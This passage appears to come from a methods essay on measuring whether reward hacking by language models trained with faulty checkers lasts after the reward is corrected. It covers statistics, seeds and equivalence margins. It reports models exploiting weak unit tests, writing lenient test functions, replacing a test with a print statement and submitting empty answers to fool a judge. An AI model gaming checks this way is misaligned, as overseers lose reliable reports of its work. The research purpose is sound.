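The test tasks must not appear in any phase of training, including the corrective phase. Problems from a public benchmark may have been in the model's training data without the experimenter knowing. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem and could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that has memorized a problem may still solve it after losing the ability to solve similar ones, so it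 is safer to write new tasks or generate them with a program.

The held-out tasks also need to be the right difficulty. In Zhang's study of weak unit tests, the two kinds of training produced no difference on one group of 20 held-out tasks. The original model had never solved 17 of them, so its success rate could hardly fall. An experimenter can choose tasks that the original model solves some of the time in a separate pilot run.

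Scoring by the true reward means accepting a right answer in any valid format or language, which ordinary checkers often fail to do. According to Gupta and Joshi, an audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, and that the usual reasons for rejection were language, formatting or notation. The rule that finds the final answer in the text can also change the score. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only this rule, and one model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. If a product requires English, the experimenter should report the language of the answers as a separate measure.

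The test of ability must also close the loopholes, while a separate test for habits leaves them open and uses the original training prompts. It helps to label solving and cheating separately. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems where a model could supply its own test function. They labelled a program a hack if its test function was too lenient, even if the program solved the problem. That label is reasonable for studying how hacking spreads, but using it to measure ability would count working programs as failures.

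### One attempt or many?

The usual score is success on one attempt, written pass@1. Success within k attempts, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If the model writes n answers to a question and c of them are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 right answers out of 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is 45%.

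Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each question on any try, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@16 scores are nearly 100% and 50%. A corrected reward could reinforce right answers to every question in the first model, but to only half of them in the second. So pass@k helps predict whether a damaged model can recover, but pass@1 is the better measure for judging whether the harm is lasting if users will get only one answer.

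Reporting both can reveal a loss that an average hides. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, yet their pass@1 did not fall.

But many attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that never solves a question still has a 47% chance of passing at least once in 64 attempts. Guessing causes the same problem, since 16 random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer at least once 99% of the time.

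### Why the training record cannot replace an audit

Moya and colleagues proved in 2026 that the record of a training run is not enough, in general, to identify the checker's mistakes. The record they considered includes every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the model's weights, probabilities and gradients, and leaves out only information about correctness from outside the checker.

The proof compares two situations with the same checker. In the first, every accepted answer is right, and in the second, some are wrong. The training algorithm uses only the checker's verdicts, so it behaves identically in both, and the records have the same distribution. If an alarm based on these records goes off 30% of the time when some accepted answers are wrong, it must also go off 30% of the time when all of them are right.

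Two further results follow from the same argument:

- Even an experimenter who knows that some accepted answers are wrong cannot reliably tell which ones. For any method that uses only the record, there is a possible truth under which it mislabels a given answer at least half the time.
- No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without also risking a loss of right ones.

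Moya and colleagues assume a fixed checker that accepts every right answer. Letting it reject some right answers would leave even more possibilities open, so detection would be no easier. Reading the logs can still be useful despite this result. A programmer who sees a model replace a test with a print statement knows that this is not a solution, but that knowledge comes from the programmer, not the logs. Signs such as falling entropy or shorter answers can likewise be useful only if someone has compared them with correctness on similar tasks.

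In Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment, a model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the checker tested only the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% were right.

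An independent audit of the held-out test can be fairly small. If someone checks 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no mistakes, the true share of mistakes is probably below 1% (the 95% upper bound). The audit should also cover rejected answers, and it should sample each run separately because a systematic error may affect one run more than the other. The auditor should not be told which run an answer came from. Random errors at equal rates in both runs only shrink the gap between their scores, multiplying it by J (1 minus the false-positive and false-negative rates). If a grader is wrong 20% of the time in each direction, true scores of 80% and 70% become 68% and 62%.

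### More reward, almost the same held-out score

Zhang's study shows that training reward can be a poor measure of ability. The model trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the one trained with the larger test set. On 292 held-out tasks, it scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Most of the extra reward therefore came from easier tests rather than greater ability.

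Zhang set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss before collecting any pilot data. The upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points by the main method and at most 1.07 by any of six methods, so the result passed. But training raised held-out scores by only about two points on average, so a loss of 1.5 points would have been roughly three quarters of the gain, and even 0.75 would be more than a third. The held-out effect was small in points, but the loss could still be sizeable relative to what the models learned.

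The held-out tests were also flawed. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded training programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others failed because the larger set rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, expected a different convention or timed out. The held-out score used the same kind of tests as the control's reward, so a control that had learned their quirks would have had an advantage. The tiny gap is somewhat more convincing given this possible advantage.

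Results for subgroups were much less stable. On 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were known to be weak, the first model did 1.60 points worse after training with weak tests, but a second model did 1.39 points better. Five tasks accounted for 60% of the first model's drop. Zhang chose this breakdown after seeing the data and labelled it exploratory. An experimenter who expects damage on a certain type of task should name that type in advance and include enough of those tasks to measure the damage.

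### How many tasks?

A score of 80% on 500 tasks is an estimate of how the model would do on all tasks of that kind. For two independent scores near 80%, each on 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.025.

The uncertainty is about 5 points either way (two standard errors). Reducing it to 2 points takes about 3,200 tasks per run, because the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks.

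Testing both models on the same held-out tasks usually makes the comparison more precise. Tasks that both models solve, or that both fail, add nothing to the difference between their scores, and the standard error of that difference is about √(d/n), where d is the share of tasks that only one model solves and n is the number of tasks. If d is 12%, two standard errors are 3.1 percentage points with 500 tasks and 2 points with 1,200.

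The 12% is the median in Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed language models and their originals. Two separately trained models may well disagree more often, so an experimenter should first measure d on two clean controls. d can be high even when average scores are similar. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 points of each other on GSM8K, but 17.7% of the problems were solved by only one of them.

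Sampling more answers per task removes some of the noise, but it can't replace more tasks. Sixteen answers to each of 500 questions give a good measure of performance on those questions, but the sample for estimating performance on other questions is still only 500.

### How many runs?

Adding test tasks measures one trained model's score more precisely, but it doesn't reduce the variation between models trained with different random seeds. If final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the difference in mean score between two conditions is about 4.5 points either way with three runs per condition, even with unlimited test tasks. Ten runs per condition narrow it to about 1.9 points either way.

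For this reason, Zhang treated each seed as one observation, despite having thousands of test answers. With only five pairs of runs, a test that randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference has 32 possible patterns, so its one-sided p-value can't go below 1/32 (about 0.031), even if all five differences have the same sign.

In a recovery experiment, each seed should be used for a full run that includes both the training on the wrong reward and the corrective training. Five corrective runs from one damaged checkpoint show how much recovery varies for that checkpoint, but they include only one example of the damage.

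Averages are misleading when only some runs collapse. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a language model judged answers to math problems. Five of the 10 seeds collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. If the five surviving runs scored 80% and the five collapsed ones 2%, the mean would be 41%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 70% that contained none of the ten scores. A developer would learn more from the share of runs that collapsed and the scores of those that survived.

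In the same experiment, a few extreme runs pulled the mean well above the median. Training the judge to resist such answers reduced the mean number of false positives per run from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The mean therefore greatly overstates how many false positives a typical run had before the training.

Even the share of collapsed runs is uncertain with so few seeds. If 5 of 10 runs collapse, the 95% confidence interval for the collapse rate is 19% to 81%. If the true rate is 50%, an experimenter with three seeds has a one-in-eight chance of seeing no collapse.

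The timing of the damage also varies. Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs under 33 combinations of model, settings and task order. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. For the eight combinations with ten runs each, they tested how well the median onset in five runs predicted the median in the other five. The average error was 23.5%, and for one combination it was 44.5%. The average includes one combination with no error, probably because most of its runs never reached the onset and were assigned the last step instead. Without that combination, the average is 26.9%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, had an average error of 11.3%.

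This variation complicates any experiment that corrects the reward at a fixed step. If the correction comes at step 200, a run that began hacking at step 80 has hacked for 120 steps, while a run that would have begun at step 220 hasn't hacked at all. Averaging their recoveries would combine the correction's effect on existing hacking with its effect in preventing hacking. The experimenter should record when hacking begins in each run and plot recovery against the length of exposure. Runs that never hacked should stay in the main comparison, because without them it would measure the faulty reward's effect only when a model exploits it, rather than its overall effect.

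### When is a gap small enough?

Suppose a corrective run finishes 4 points below its control, give or take 5 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the true gap could be as large as 9 points. A small or noisy experiment will often produce a non-significant result whether or not the model has recovered.

To show recovery, the experimenter has to rule out a gap large enough to matter. This requires setting an equivalence margin, the largest gap that would still be negligible. If the clean control gains 20 points during training, a margin of 2 points would allow a loss of a tenth of that gain. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests, checks whether the corrective run is worse than the control by at least the margin and whether it is better by at least the margin. If the experimenter can reject each possibility at the 5% level, the runs count as equivalent. This is the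 same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the gap to be entirely inside the margin.

The first test is enough if the only question is recovery, and Zhang used a one-sided test of this kind. The second is still a useful check, because a corrective run that clearly beats its control suggests that the control had poor settings or too little training.

Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they could choose the conclusion by choosing the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their prediction loss. With a margin of 0.02, five pairs were equivalent, and with 0.03, all ten were.

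For example, an experiment might have five pairs of runs and a margin of 2 points. The clean control and the corrective run in each pair share a random seed. The control finishes ahead by 0.2, 2.6, −0.8, 2.9 and 1.1 points, so the average gap is 1.2. The standard deviation is 1.57 and the standard error is 1.57/√5 = 0.70. With five pairs, the 90% interval extends 2.13 standard errors on either side of the average, from −0.3 to 2.7.

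The interval includes zero, so the experiment has not shown a gap. The interval also extends past 2, so the experiment has not shown equivalence either. The result is unresolved, and it would be wrong to report it as a recovery or as lasting harm. The table compares it with other possible results.

| 90% interval for the gap (points) | Verdict with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| −0.6 to 0.9 | Equivalent |
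| 0.4 to 1.98 | A detectable gap, but within the margin |
| −0.3 to 2.7 | Unresolved |
| 0.8 to 3.6 | A gap that may or may not exceed the margin |
| 2.4 to 5.1 | A gap larger than the margin |

The second row is what the example would give with 13 pairs instead of five, if the average and the spread stayed the same. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, has a real case of this kind. It used a margin of 10 points to compare models' scores in the two languages, and four models had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points but still counted as equivalent. That margin matched the benchmark's difficulty levels, but it would be far too generous for a recovery experiment in which training gained only 20 points.

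Unresolved results are common. Epifano used "unresolved" as a formal verdict and fixed the margins in advance. In one comparison, deleting a quarter of the bad medical examples before training lowered the misalignment rate by 1.7 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 5.4 points to a rise of 2.0. The margin was 1.85 points, so Epifano did not conclude that deletion had no effect. When a different language model judged the same answers, the comparison counted as a real drop, so the judge also needs to be chosen beforehand.

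Equivalence takes more data than many experimenters expect. For two models tested on the same tasks, Singh calculates the number of tasks as

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²,

where m is the margin. With d = 12% and m = 2 points, this gives 1,855 tasks. Singh describes this as enough for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true gap is zero. That is correct for a one-sided test, but both tests together would succeed only about 60% of the time, and reaching 80% takes about 2,570 tasks. If the true gap is 1 point, even the one-sided test needs about 7,400. None of these figures includes variation between seeds.

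### What should a study report?

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a list of what studies of faulty checkers should report, and the list is good for describing the checker. They recommend reporting error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, which would show whether the checker gets worse as the model learns to exploit it. They also recommend using more than one family of models, comparisons with random and format-based rewards, and tests newer than the model. These recommendations address real weaknesses, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model and several important results came from a single seed.

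The list is less complete as a guide to deciding whether harm lasts, which was not its purpose. A study could follow every item without training a clean control or correcting the reward. It could also satisfy the request for "seeds or variance" by reporting only a standard deviation, which doesn't show whether some runs collapsed while others stayed healthy.

| Gupta and Joshi's list | What a claim about lasting harm also needs |
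|---|---|
| Checker error rates at the start and end of training | The same rates just before and just after the correction |
| True reward alongside training reward | The clean control's held-out score at the same points |
| Final and best checkpoints | The length of the corrective phase, the learning-rate schedule and anything reset at the switch |
| Seeds or variance | Every run's final score and the number of collapses |
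| Success on one attempt and on many | The margin, fixed in advance, and the interval for the gap |

Singh's shorter standard for compressed models covers part of what is missing. Researchers who follow it declare a margin, test equivalence on the same tasks, report how many individual answers changed, compare the number of tasks with the number required, and release the result for every task. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with results for the individual tasks behind it. Publishing those results takes almost no extra work once the tests have run, and other researchers could then use them to apply a stricter margin or look for damage on one type of task without repeating the training.
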